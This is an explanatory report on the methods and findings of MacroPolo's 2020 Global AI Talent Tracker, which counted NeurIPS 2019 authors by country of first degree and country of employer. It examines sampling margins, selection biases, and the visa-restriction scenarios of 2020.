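# MacroPolo's 2020 Global AI Talent Tracker, its method and its findings

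## Counting AI researchers before 2020

The Global AI Talent Tracker, published by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo in June 2020, is a study of where leading artificial-intelligence researchers come from and where they work. The Tracker found that China was the largest single source of these researchers, with 29%, and that American institutions employed 59%. Both figures describe people who wrote papers for the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large and selective annual meeting on machine learning. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the article that accompanied the launch, calls them "top-tier" researchers and equates them with roughly the top 20% of the field.

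MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, which former US Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson founded in 2011 to foster relations between the United States and China. It specialized in the Chinese economy. MacroPolo (2017) introduced itself to "fellow China-watchers" with a timeline of Beijing's economic reforms and a database of Chinese investors, and did not mention AI. Damien Ma founded MacroPolo and led it until it closed in 2025, according to Gavekal's short biography, *Damien Ma*. The Paulson Institute (2020) credited the Tracker to Matt Sheehan, a fellow at MacroPolo, and Ishan Banerjee, and said it built on MacroPolo's analysis from 2018 and 2019. Most of that earlier analysis concerned Chinese researchers, and its gaps explain much of the Tracker's design.

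### How a paper gets into NeurIPS

Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, and other researchers decide which to accept. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2019) gives that year's rules. Authors sent an abstract by 16 May and the full paper, at most eight pages before references, a week later. Reviewers and the area chairs above them could not see who had written a paper, though the most senior chairs could. Authors then had a week to write a one-page response to the first reviews. The criteria for judging papers were technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity.

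In a data post that December, the programme chairs of NeurIPS (2019) counted 15,920 authors of submitted papers and more than 4,500 reviewers. They accepted 1,428 of the 6,614 papers still under consideration at the end, or 21.6%. They also found that the review was not fully anonymous. Authors had already posted 54% of the submissions online as preprints, and about a fifth of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. The acceptance rate was 34% for papers that a reviewer had seen online and 17% for papers that had not been posted. The chairs could not tell whether authors tended to post better papers early or reviewers favoured well-known names. The same uncertainty affects any use of NeurIPS acceptance as a measure of ability.

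Accepted papers are also graded. Synced's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019) lists 36 papers that earned a full talk (an "oral presentation"), 164 that earned a five-minute spotlight, and 1,228 that were shown only as posters. About one submission in 190 earned an oral. Analysts could therefore study two groups. MacroPolo called researchers with orals the most elite, and it called researchers with accepted papers in general "upper-tier" in 2019 and "top-tier" in the Tracker. Some older sources use NIPS instead of NeurIPS because the conference changed its acronym in 2018, as the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 Conference Review* notes.

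### Why analysts turned to conference authors

The alternative was to count everyone who works in AI, but those counts varied widely. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports several of them. Element AI, a Montreal startup, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could build machine-learning systems. That December, Tencent, the Chinese internet company, put the talent pool at 200,000 to 300,000. Element AI then searched LinkedIn profiles and found 22,000 researchers with recent doctorates, or up to 90,000 people if older doctorates were included. Later in 2018, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, the Silicon Valley company Diffbot searched the web for people with machine-learning skills and found 720,325. The highest of these figures is more than seventy times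 the lowest, but the companies were counting different things. IndustryWeek also pointed out that at least one of them sold AI services to firms that feared they could not hire their own experts.

The choice of measure mattered even more for comparisons between countries. Element AI conceded that its LinkedIn method favoured Western, English-language sources. Its next report, Element AI (2019), combined a search for self-described specialists with a count of authors at 21 conferences. The self-described specialists clustered in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Germany, but when the company looked at the most-cited authors, China ranked just behind the United States.

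Conference papers avoid some of this. Their author lists are public, reviewers screen the papers, and computer scientists make their reputations at conferences. *Journals for Certification*, an essay in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts the field with every other discipline, where journals matter most. Computer scientists usually judge quality by publication in selective conferences. Sheehan counted people partly because leading AI research is fairly open, which he argued makes talent one of the easiest ingredients of national AI strength to measure directly.

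A conference count by employer still doesn't show where researchers came from, which a China specialist would also want to know. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018), a report on Chinese AI policy, reproduces a Japanese government institute's tally of presenters at AAAI, another leading AI conference. Between 2010 and 2015, the share from organisations in China rose from 12.1% to 20.5%, while the American share fell from 55.2% to 48.4%. The tally counts a researcher from Beijing who had moved to Stanford as American, just like one who grew up in California. In *The Talent*, part of an online project on China's AI ambitions, MacroPolo criticised most existing maps of AI talent for capturing a single moment and ignoring differences in skill. MacroPolo looked up each author's current employer and the place of their first degree. The Tracker uses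 theCountry of the first degree as a proxy for nationality and calls it the researcher's country of origin.

### The elite: oral presentations in 2017 and 2018

Ding applied this approach to the oral presentations at NeurIPS 2017 and found that 14% of the authors were of Chinese origin and 1% worked at Chinese institutions. China educated a fair share of the best researchers but employed very few of them, and every later study in the series measured this gap.

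Joy Dantong Ma, a MacroPolo analyst, repeated the exercise a year later and extended it to every country. *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open*, published by MacroPolo in April 2019, covered all 113 researchers who wrote the 30 papers presented orally at NeurIPS 2018. Sixty-eight of them, or 60%, worked at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which ranked second. Only 29% had earned their first degree in the United States. Of the 68 in America, 38 had come from abroad, more of them from China than from any other country. Ten of the 113 researchers were Chinese, of whom nine were already in the United States and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

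Ma looked up the whole group, so these numbers have no sampling error, but they cover very few people. Six more Chinese authors would have raised the 2018 share from about 9% to Ding's 14%, so the apparent fall between the two years could easily be chance. Ma's evidence that Chinese graduates stay in America is based on only five people, those among the ten who had already finished their graduate degrees. The figure for all foreign researchers in the group, 87% of whom started work at an American institution after the doctorate, is based on somewhat more. The article also argued that America should "double down" on importing talent and that tighter visa rules put its lead at risk. This policy conclusion does not change the count, but it predates the Tracker by a year.

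### The wider group: sampling by surname

Thirty papers a year is too small a sample to show much about a field in which thousands of people publish. In MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (May 2019), Sheehan studied the wider group of authors accepted at NeurIPS 2018. There were 3,824 of them, too many to look up one by one, so he picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of those at random, and searched for each person's education and employer. He then scaled the results back up.

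A surname is weak evidence of where someone grew up, since many people named Chen or Wang come from Singapore or San Francisco. So Sheehan looked up the country of the first degree, or of the high school where he could find it, and estimated that 955 of the 1,087 were what he called Chinese-born. They made up a quarter of all the authors, compared with 9% of Ma's elite group.

The estimate of a quarter is more reliable than a sample of 69 might suggest, because the share could not have exceeded 28% even if everyone on the surname list had been Chinese. Sheehan gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Applied to the surname group, this puts the number of Chinese-origin authors between about 870 and 1,040, or 23% to 27% of the total. The margin does not cover some errors. Sheehan counted researchers as American if they had left China before university and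 he could not trace their high school. In the other direction, he dropped some authors at Chinese institutions because he could not find where they had studied. He thought the two errors might partly offset each other, which is plausible but unchecked.

Sheehan's figures on where these people worked are less precise. He put 59% of the Chinese-origin authors at American institutions, 33% at Chinese ones and around 9% elsewhere. These percentages are based on only about sixty people, so the 59% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The American lead over China is still larger than sampling error would explain, though not by much. Sheehan also assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, as the Tracker later did under its headquarters rule. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution, so the 59% includes some people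 who had never left China. Hong Kong institutions counted as Chinese.

The weakest figure in Sheehan's MacroPolo study was the share of Chinese-origin authors who stayed in the United States after graduate school there, which is also the figure most obviously useful in an argument about visas. Nearly 60% of the Chinese-origin authors had gone to graduate school in the United States, but Sheehan could count only the 14 who had since taken a job somewhere other than the university that trained them. Eleven worked for American institutions and three for Chinese ones, so he estimated that 78% stayed. The margin of error was 22 points, which means the true share could have been anywhere from a little over half to nearly everyone. The study gives these details in its notes, but its headline takeaway is that "a large majority" stayed.

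### Ten years of authors

Each of these counts covered a single year, but MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, which Ma published in July 2019, covered a decade. It drew on a database of 15,616 NeurIPS authors. The number with a first degree from China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. Ma estimated that there were 2,788 such authors over the decade, give or take 10%, and that about three-quarters of them were working outside China, mostly in the United States.

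The tenfold growth in China's authors came partly from the growth of the conference itself. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, which covered the study, adds that the 100 authors in 2009 were 14% of the total and the 1,000 in 2018 were a quarter. China's share not quite doubled, while the total number of authors grew more than fivefold.

Ma credited the rise to Chinese universities that had rushed to set up AI programmes after Beijing singled out the subject in 2012, with the growth spreading from Tsinghua and Peking University to less famous places such as Wuhan and Dalian. According to MIT Technology Review, the biggest jump came between 2017 and 2018, after the government's national AI plan. New degrees created under the plan can hardly explain that jump, because a student who enrolled in 2017 would have been in the second year of university when NeurIPS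 2018 took place. Most of the researchers behind the jump had started their studies years earlier, and many were probably in American doctoral programmes by then.

Ma and Sheehan broadly agree on who left. Ma's central estimates put 61% of the China-educated authors in the United States, compared with Sheehan's 59%. These figures only weakly confirm each other, since Ma's margin on the American figure was 23% either way and the two studies covered different years. Neither study could follow people over time. Ma told MIT Technology Review that many Chinese researchers take a doctorate in America, go home for the first part of a career and later move back. A record of current employers shows only where such a person was working at the time.

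### One country at a time

By the summer of 2019, MacroPolo had a decent estimate that about a quarter of NeurIPS authors came from China, but it did not know how that compared with other countries. Sheehan had looked up only authors with Chinese surnames, and Ma's ten-year study had only separated authors with a Chinese first degree from everyone else. Neither had divided the remaining three-quarters by country, so Americans might have outnumbered the Chinese or fallen well short of them. Only Ma's count of the 113 oral authors compared countries of origin. The United States led China by about three to one in that group, but it was too small and too exceptional to represent the rest.

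The same gap made it impossible to say how far the United States depended on foreign researchers in general. The 2019 studies gave a rough idea of how many Chinese researchers worked there, but outside the elite group they did not show how many Indians, Iranians or Europeans did, or what fraction of the American workforce had come from abroad. Without knowing what share of researchers left India or France, nobody could tell whether it was unusual for a majority of China's to leave.

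Surnames are a usable first filter for China because most authors with a Chinese surname studied there. But surnames don't distinguish Americans from Canadians, Australians or Britons, so more surname lists would not have helped to count researchers from the United States, the most important country for the comparison. For the Tracker, Sheehan and Banerjee dropped the surname filter and drew papers at random, regardless of who wrote them.

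## How the 2020 study was done

Sheehan and Banerjee randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS had accepted and looked up everyone who had written them, which gave a sample of 675 people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up study, gives the fullest account of this procedure in a note.

Sheehan and Banerjee used public sources, including LinkedIn and researchers' personal or academic websites. For each of the 675 researchers, they recorded the university and country of the first degree and of graduate study, along with the person's affiliation in 2019. For the affiliation, they noted both the country where the person worked and the country where the institution had its headquarters.

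The study drew a random sample of papers, which required only the conference's list of titles. Sampling people at random would have required a list of several thousand authors with the duplicates merged. Sampling papers made a worldwide comparison feasible, but it also affects the margins of error and gives some researchers a better chance of selection than others.

### Who counts as Chinese, and who as American

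A first degree is easy to find and gives some indication of where a person grew up, though Sheehan and Zhuang call it only "a rough proxy" for origin. The 2020 variables start at university, so someone who left Shanghai at eighteen for a bachelor's degree at MIT counts as American. This credits extra researchers to countries whose colleges attract many foreign undergraduates, such as the United States. The US share of researchers by birth is therefore probably lower than its share by first degree.

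MacroPolo uses the same proxy to count "immigrants or foreign nationals," which it defines as people working outside the country of their first degree. This includes an American who earned a first degree in Montreal and returned to Boston to work, but not a Chinese citizen who earned one at MIT and stayed in Boston.

Sheehan and Banerjee kept the 2019 headquarters rule for employers. The rule matters at least as much for Europe as for Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a supplement to the second edition, reports that most of Europe's top-tier researchers outside academia work for American companies, and gives Google's DeepMind in London as an example. DeepMind had a large presence at the 2019 conference, with 152 entries in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview*, a website's tally of authors and affiliations, compared with 138 for the University of California,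 Berkeley.

The headquarters rule suits questions about which country's institutions direct the research, but it is a poor fit for questions about where people live or whose visa rules apply to them. MacroPolo's launch article went by headquarters when it broke down the American workforce by origin, and by physical location when it showed where graduates of Chinese universities had ended up. By location, 34% of those graduates were in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, who describe institutions, put 37% at Chinese ones. The Microsoft example can't explain this difference, because it would make the institutional figure lower. Chinese companies' laboratories abroad or gaps in the data might explain it. The difference is only about six people, but it is a reason not to mix figures from the two sources.

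Sheehan and Banerjee also counted graduate students as working where they studied. MacroPolo estimated in its launch article that sending every international student home would remove more than 60% of the top-tier students in the United States and nearly 20% of all top-tier researchers there. Those figures imply that students made up a little under a third of the top-tier researchers in the United States.

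Including students is reasonable in a count of who does AI research, since a doctoral student who writes a NeurIPS paper is doing that work. It is less suitable for claims about which researchers a country keeps. A second-year student on a temporary visa and a professor who has spent thirty years in California each add one to the American figure, but only the professor has clearly settled in the country.

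### What "top-tier" means

The "top 20%" in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, the study's main page, comes from the conference's acceptance rate of 21.6%. That rate describes papers, and applying it to people takes several inferences that aren't fully justified.

In total, 15,920 people submitted papers. Stephen Hsu's *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post on the Tracker, puts the number with an accepted paper at about 5,000. The sample supports this estimate, since 1,428 papers with an average of 3.86 authors would list about 5,500 names, some of them more than once. So about 31% of the people who submitted had a paper accepted. This is higher than the share of papers accepted because one accepted paper counts for all its authors and many authors submit several papers.

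The second effect can be large. The NeurIPS programme chairs reported that 85 authors submitted at least ten papers each, and that their average acceptance rate was 24.7%, only slightly above the overall rate. If the decisions were independent, someone with ten submissions at that rate would have about a 94% chance of at least one acceptance, while someone of similar ability with a single submission would have about a 25% chance.

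The acceptance rate also depends on which submissions are counted. *Impressions from NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver* (Coadou, 2020), a physicist's slides about the meeting, reports that the organisers filtered 9,185 papers down to 6,743. The conference accepted 15.5% of the original 9,185. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the conference accepted 25.6% of papers in 2022, but it still describes the accepted authors as roughly the top 20%.

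A larger problem is that none of these denominators includes AI researchers who submitted nothing to NeurIPS, so the 20% is not a share of all the world's AI researchers. "Top-tier" is best read as "wrote a paper that a selective conference accepted", and the 20% as a rough indication of how selective the conference was.

### How precise the percentages are

If Sheehan and Banerjee had drawn the 675 people one by one, the 95% margin of error on a share p would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/675). That is ±3.4 percentage points for the 29% of researchers who came from China and ±3.7 for the 59% who worked at American institutions.

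But they drew papers, and co-authors resemble each other. If a professor in Beijing writes a paper with three local students, one draw adds four Chinese-origin researchers to the sample. Those four carry less information than four people drawn separately. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

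Here m is the average number of people per cluster, 675/175, or about 3.86. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two co-authors are than two authors picked at random. It is 0 if co-authors are no more alike, and 1 if everyone on a paper comes from the same country. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2.86 × 0.3, or about 1.86. Multiplying the margin on the 29% by the square root of that, 1.36, widens it from ±3.4 points to ±4.7. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since measuring ρ would require the study's records for each paper. Other values of ρ give the following margins.

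| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people | Margin on 29% | Margin on 59% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 675 | ±3.4 | ±3.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 525 | ±3.9 | ±4.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 363 | ±4.7 | ±5.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 278 | ±5.3 | ±5.8 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 175 | ±6.7 | ±7.3 |

ρ is probably higher for the country of work than for the country of origin, because co-authors often share an employer even when they grew up on different continents.

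The formula assumes that every paper has the same number of authors, but a dataset of NeurIPS 2019 papers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, has author lists of up to 21 names. This variation widens the margins of error a little further. But the sample covered an eighth of all the accepted papers, which narrows the margins by about 6% for claims about that year's NeurIPS authors, though not for claims about AI researchers in general.

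The main comparisons still hold. China led the United States by nine points as a country of origin, with a margin of about ±7 on that gap at a ρ of 0.3. The American lead as an employer was far larger than any margin in the table. Paper Copilot's tally provides a rough outside check on the employment figures. It lists eight countries, with 2,992 entries for the United States and 728 for China, or 57.5% and 14% of the eight-country total. Their true shares must be somewhat lower because that total leaves out other countries. By comparison, the Tracker's 59% for the United States is a little high and its 10.6% for China is probably a little low. Sampling error could explain both differences, and so could the headquarters rule if Paper Copilot went by location.

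The estimates are less reliable for countries with small shares. China Banking News, reporting the Tracker's results, lists Canada as the origin of 5% of researchers, the United Kingdom of 4%, and Iran and Israel of 3% each. Three percent of 675 is about 20 people. With the same illustrative clustering, the margin for a 3% share is ±1.8 points, so Iran's share could be anywhere from just over 1% to nearly 5%. Canada's margin is ±2.2 points. Another draw of 175 papers could easily change the order of these countries, and one large research group could change the position of any of them.

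Estimates for subgroups are less precise. About 196 people in the sample had a first degree from China, so the share of them in the United States, 56%, has a margin of error of ±7 points before allowing for clustering. Dividing the group further, by graduate school or by whether someone has finished studying, leaves fewer people and widens the margin.

### Why prolific authors are more likely to appear

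Each accepted paper had a 12% chance of selection, so researchers with more papers were more likely to have at least one selected. Sergey Levine of Berkeley, who had the most accepted papers that year with twelve, had about a 79% chance. Francis Bach, a French researcher with ten, had about a 73% chance.

The sample therefore represents author slots on NeurIPS papers better than it represents individual NeurIPS authors. It favours people with many papers, who are often heads of large laboratories. This bias can't be very strong, because 5,500 author slots shared among about 5,000 people average 1.1 papers each, so most people must have had only one. Its effect on the national shares depends on where the prolific authors work. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection would remove the bias, but an analyst who wants to know who produces the research might prefer to let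 Levine count for more.

### A discrepancy of seven people

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2020 data and found that "exactly 100" of the 675 researchers in the sample were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. The published percentages imply a few more. About 398 people, or 59% of the sample, worked at American institutions, and 27% of them, about 107, had a first degree from China. Taking 56% of the Chinese-origin group instead gives about 110. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even the lowest values that round to 59% and 27% give nearly 105.

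MacroPolo's figure of 10.6% for the share working in China has a similar problem, because 71 people out of 675 would be 10.5% and 72 would be 10.7%.

One possible cause is missing data. If Sheehan and Banerjee could not find a first degree for some researchers and left them out of the percentages, the 100 could be 27% of about 370 people. The other 28 of the 398 at American institutions, or 7%, would have had no known degree. This would be unsurprising, since Sheehan had dropped some authors for the same reason in 2019. If the gaps were more common among people at Chinese institutions, as they were that year, the 29% would be slightly too low.

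Fractional counting is another possibility. Each author on a four-author paper would count as a quarter, so totals need not be whole numbers. MacroPolo used a fractional count of authors to rank institutions in its second edition. The 2020 launch article also says at one point that foreign-educated scientists produced two-thirds of the top-tier "papers" at US institutions, where one would expect a share of researchers. That could reflect fractional counting or loose wording, but neither is established. Seven people are about 1% of the sample, well within the sampling error, but it is safer not to calculate headcounts from the published percentages.

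### Who never appears at NeurIPS

All of this concerns how well 675 people represent the authors at one conference. It is harder to tell whether those authors represent a country's AI talent, and a larger sample would not settle that.

MacroPolo raised part of the objection in May 2019, when it called NeurIPS "necessarily incomplete" as a measure of national talent. It recommended adding citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests, and promised to do so later. A year later, the Tracker still used only NeurIPS. The choice of conference can matter a lot. In Ding's AAAI figures for 2015, organisations in China already had about twice the share that the Tracker gave them at NeurIPS four years later. The headquarters rule may explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, since that would require a very large number of Microsoft employees.

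Hsu thought conference papers probably left out much of the world-class work inside China's large technology companies, especially on building systems at scale. The only Chinese names on the Tracker's list of leading institutions were Tsinghua and Peking University, and he said he would be surprised if most of China's top AI talent was there and not at those companies. He didn't count the missing people, and he still considered the conference "a reasonable proxy" for the field. But his objection is plausible, and if he was right, the Tracker understated how much top AI talent China employed. American technology companies, in contrast, published heavily at the time. Google alone had 309 entries in Paper Copilot's tally, more than any university.

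Promotion rules could have the opposite effect. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), which applied the Tracker's method to a later conference, warns that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to appear at NeurIPS. It says that academics often need papers from top conferences to win promotion, and that China's habit of releasing AI models openly may also encourage publication. America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Academic incentives may already have raised China's numbers in 2019, but the secrecy of American laboratories mostly affects later editions.

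MacroPolo's first reason for the choice was that these researchers are the most likely to open up new areas of research and to apply AI to hard practical problems. It reported no test of this claim, but the conference's record offers some support. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in a Google paper at NeurIPS in 2017. The argument is stronger for new methods than for applications, where Hsu's engineers at Chinese firms may matter just as much without ever writing a paper.

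The other defence of using a single conference is that it allows comparison over time. MacroPolo kept NeurIPS for its second edition "to compare apples to apples", and Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the 2026 continuation of the series, repeats the argument. If NeurIPS always undercounts Chinese companies by about the same amount, the bias largely drops out of a comparison between two years, which is a good reply to the charge that one conference is incomplete. But the bias could change. If American laboratories began keeping secret the work they used to publish, the American share would fall even if nobody moved.

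Politics can also distort the series. In March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference. A sizable boycott would appear in the next count as a fall in Chinese talent.

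## What the study found in June 2020

More of the researchers in the Tracker earned their first degrees in China than anywhere else, and more worked for US employers than for those of any other country. The table gives the shares that China Banking News reported at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang later put Europe's share of first degrees at 17%, one percentage point lower than in the table.

| Country or region | Where researchers took a first degree | Where their employer was based |
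|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 11% |
| United States | 20% | 59% |
| Europe without the United Kingdom | 18% | 10% |
| India | 8% | not listed |
| Canada | 5% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 4% |
| Iran | 3% | not listed |
| Israel | 3% | not listed |

American institutions employed about three times as many top-tier researchers as American colleges had produced. Chinese institutions employed fewer than two-fifths as many as Chinese universities had produced. Few worked in India because nearly all researchers with an Indian first degree had gone abroad, as MacroPolo's second edition reported for 2019. Canada and the United Kingdom each employed about as many as they had produced, though equal totals can hide a lot of movement in both directions.

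### Where China's graduates went

Tsinghua University in Beijing educated more future top-tier researchers as undergraduates than any other university, by a wide margin. Most of the researchers who graduated from Chinese universities then left the country. MacroPolo found 56% of the Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and 34% in China when counted by location. Sheehan and Zhuang give 56% and 37% when counted by institution.

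MacroPolo found that 88% of the Chinese-origin researchers who had completed graduate school in the United States had stayed there to work, while 10% had gone back to China. This retention rate does not apply to China's AI graduates as a whole. China Banking News left out the condition when it reported that 88% of Chinese AI doctoral students choose to work in the United States. That claim is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's finding that a third of the Chinese-origin group were in China.

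The 88% comes from a modest number of people. The chart of the Chinese-origin researchers' careers covered 128 people and left out current students, according to its note in the American Security Council Foundation's *A US Secret Weapon in AI* (2020), a repost of a New York Times article. Some of the 128 must have done their graduate work outside the United States, so the 88% describes fewer people than that and has a margin of error of at least six points. It is still much more reliable than Sheehan's 78% from the year before, which came from 14 people.

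MacroPolo pooled recent graduates with mid-career and veteran researchers, so the 88% is an average over many graduating classes and might not hold for the class of 2020. The sample also includes only people who were still writing NeurIPS papers in 2019. It would leave out a graduate who went home to build products at a Chinese company and stopped publishing. If returnees were more likely to stop publishing than those who stayed, the 88% is too high.

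Research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University suggests that this bias was small. CSET counted graduates instead of conference authors. According to the New York Times article, it found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. CSET also found that well over 80% of all international students who earned AI PhDs in the United States stayed. Sheehan claimed in the Paulson Institute's launch announcement that the overwhelming majority of foreign researchers stay "long term", and these figures are better evidence for that than the Tracker's single snapshot.

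### Who worked at American institutions

Only 31% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States. Another 27% had earned theirs in China, 11% in Europe, 11% in India, and the remaining fifth elsewhere. Most of the foreign researchers had first come to the country for graduate school, so American universities brought in much of the foreign talent that American companies employed.

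Multiplying these shares by 59% gives each group's share of the whole sample, which allows a comparison between countries of origin. Researchers with American first degrees made up 20% of the sample, and those who also worked at American institutions made up about 18%. So about nine in ten had stayed, which agrees with MacroPolo's own finding that one in ten worked abroad. The same calculation puts about four-fifths of Indian-origin researchers and a little over a third of Europeans at American institutions. These two estimates are rough, since rounding alone could put the Indian figure anywhere from about 72% to 91%.

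China's loss of graduates was moderate compared with India's. Unlike both countries, the United States kept nearly all of its own graduates and also attracted many from other countries.

Across the whole sample, 53% of researchers worked outside their country of origin, and China and India accounted for more than half of them. MacroPolo's second edition implies a slightly higher share for 2019, 55%, because it reports a fall of 13 points to 42% in 2022.

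### Why another count found less movement

Element AI's 2019 talent report found much less migration. According to the summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), about a third of the 22,400 people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 worked for an employer based outside the country where they earned their PhD.

Much of the gap between a third and 53% probably arises because the Tracker starts from the first degree and Element AI starts from the PhD. If a student takes a first degree at Tsinghua, earns a PhD at Stanford and joins Google in California, the Tracker counts a move abroad. Element AI doesn't, because the PhD and the job are in the same country. Most foreign researchers at American institutions had come for graduate school, so Element AI's count misses the move that brought them. It does include some moves that the Tracker misses, such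 as that of a French researcher who goes to Edinburgh for a PhD and then returns to Paris.

Where a study starts counting can change whether a country appears to gain or lose talent. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* (2019) reports a post-PhD inflow of 33% and outflow of 45% for Canada, compared with 21% and 18% for the United States. In the Tracker, Canada gained slightly, from 5% of first degrees to 6% of jobs. That gain is within the margin of error, but we would also expect the two measures to differ. When a foreign student earns a doctorate in Toronto and then leaves, Element AI records a loss for Canada, while the Tracker doesn't because it never counted the student as Canadian.

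The two studies also covered different conferences, which affected the American share of employment. BetaKit reports that 46% of Element AI's sample worked for US-based employers and 11% for Chinese ones, compared with 59% and 11% in the Tracker. American institutions were evidently stronger at NeurIPS than across AI conferences in general, so the 59% figure should not be applied to the whole field.

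### The most elite researchers

MacroPolo gave separate figures for its most elite group, whom Hsu describes as the people who gave presentations at the meeting. China Banking News calls them the top 0.5%, which fits the 36 oral presentations, about one in 190 submissions. MacroPolo's second edition uses "top ~2%" for its elite category, so the two labels are not interchangeable. At the main sample's average of 3.86 authors per paper, 36 papers would have about 140 authors. This estimate is in line with the previous year, when 30 oral papers had 113 authors.

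American institutions employed 65% of this group, followed by Canadian ones with 10% and French ones with 8%. The American share was only slightly higher than among all top-tier researchers, but the researchers' origins were very different. The United States had educated 35% of the most elite researchers, India 12%, China 10%, Israel 7% and France 6%. China's share was about a third of its share among all top-tier researchers.

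With so few papers, one or two large research teams could move any of these percentages by several points. But China's share of oral authors had been 14% in 2017 and about 9% in 2018, so 2019 was not the only low year. One possible reason is that many Chinese-origin authors were new to the field, since their numbers had grown so fast. Nobody tested this, and it is not obvious that newcomers would find it harder to win an oral presentation when most reviewers cannot see the names on a paper.

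The United States depended on immigration even at this level. If every elite researcher with an American first degree had stayed in the country, they would have made up 35 of the 65 percentage points, and researchers from abroad would still have made up the other 30.

### The leading institutions

Google ranked first among institutions where top-tier researchers worked, ahead of Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Microsoft Research. Eighteen of the top 25 were in the United States. Tsinghua, which ranked first in the world for educating future top-tier researchers, tied with Facebook for ninth place, and Peking University came eighteenth.

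The ranking used a sample of 175 papers, so small differences in position mean little. Paper Copilot's tally of the whole conference has the same five institutions at the top but puts MIT second instead of fourth. It also lists DeepMind separately, in sixth place. Counting DeepMind with Google would raise Google's total from 309 entries to 461, more than twice MIT's 220.

### The visa proposals of 2020

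MacroPolo released the Tracker while American politicians were considering several restrictions on foreign researchers. The launch article mentions two, which it attributes to tension with China over technology and to the economic damage from Covid-19. One would have suspended Optional Practical Training (OPT), a programme that lets foreign students work in the United States for one to three years after graduation. The other was a bill to ban visas for Chinese graduate students in any scientific or technical field. In May the New York Times had also reported a plan to cancel the visas of Chinese graduate students and researchers with direct ties to universities affiliated with China's military.

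MacroPolo used its data to estimate what would happen in three hypothetical cases. It assumed that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree.

In the first case, all international students lose their visas. America would lose over 60% of its top-tier students, or nearly 20% of all its top-tier researchers. China and India would gain the most.

In the second, only Chinese students lose them. This would remove 32% of the top-tier students in the United States. Students were a little under a third of the American total, so the overall loss would be about 10%. The number of top-tier students in China would more than triple, which means Chinese students in America outnumbered all the top-tier students in China by more than two to one.

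In the third scenario, everyone of Chinese origin who studies or works in America has to leave. MacroPolo estimated that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, the number in China would more than double, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

The published shares allow a check on the third case. Chinese-origin researchers were 27% of those at American institutions, and 27% of 59 is 15.9 points. Moving them to China gives:

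United States: 59 − 15.9 = 43.1

China: 10.6 + 15.9 = 26.5

The lead falls from 48.4 points to 16.6, a drop of 66%. Using MacroPolo's 29% instead of 27% makes the drop 71%. MacroPolo may have reached 29% by counting researchers by location instead of by employer's headquarters, which would suit a question about visas, but the launch article does not explain the figure. Either way, the lead shrinks so much because each researcher who moves from America to China lowers the American share and also raises the Chinese one.

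None of the three cases matches an actual proposal. Suspending OPT would mainly have affected recent graduates, and the plan about military-linked universities covered only some Chinese students and researchers. The third case goes far beyond any proposal because it includes professors who had lived in the country for decades and may have become citizens. It is most useful for showing how much the American lead depended on researchers from China.

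In the launch announcement, Sheehan warned that the American advantage would disappear if the country began closing its doors to foreign researchers. That warning went further than these numbers support. Even in the third case, American institutions would have about 1.6 times as many top-tier researchers as Chinese ones. China would overtake the United States only if researchers from other countries left too. If everyone with a foreign first degree went home, a case MacroPolo did not include, the United States would keep about 18% of the sample and China would have about 27%.

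### Would everyone go home?

The assumption that people return to the country of their first degree affects China's gain but not America's loss. If a fraction r of the 15.9 points goes to China and the rest to other countries, the American lead over China falls by 15.9 × (1 + r). The lead shrinks by 66% if everyone returns (r = 1), by 49% if half do, and by 33% if nobody does.

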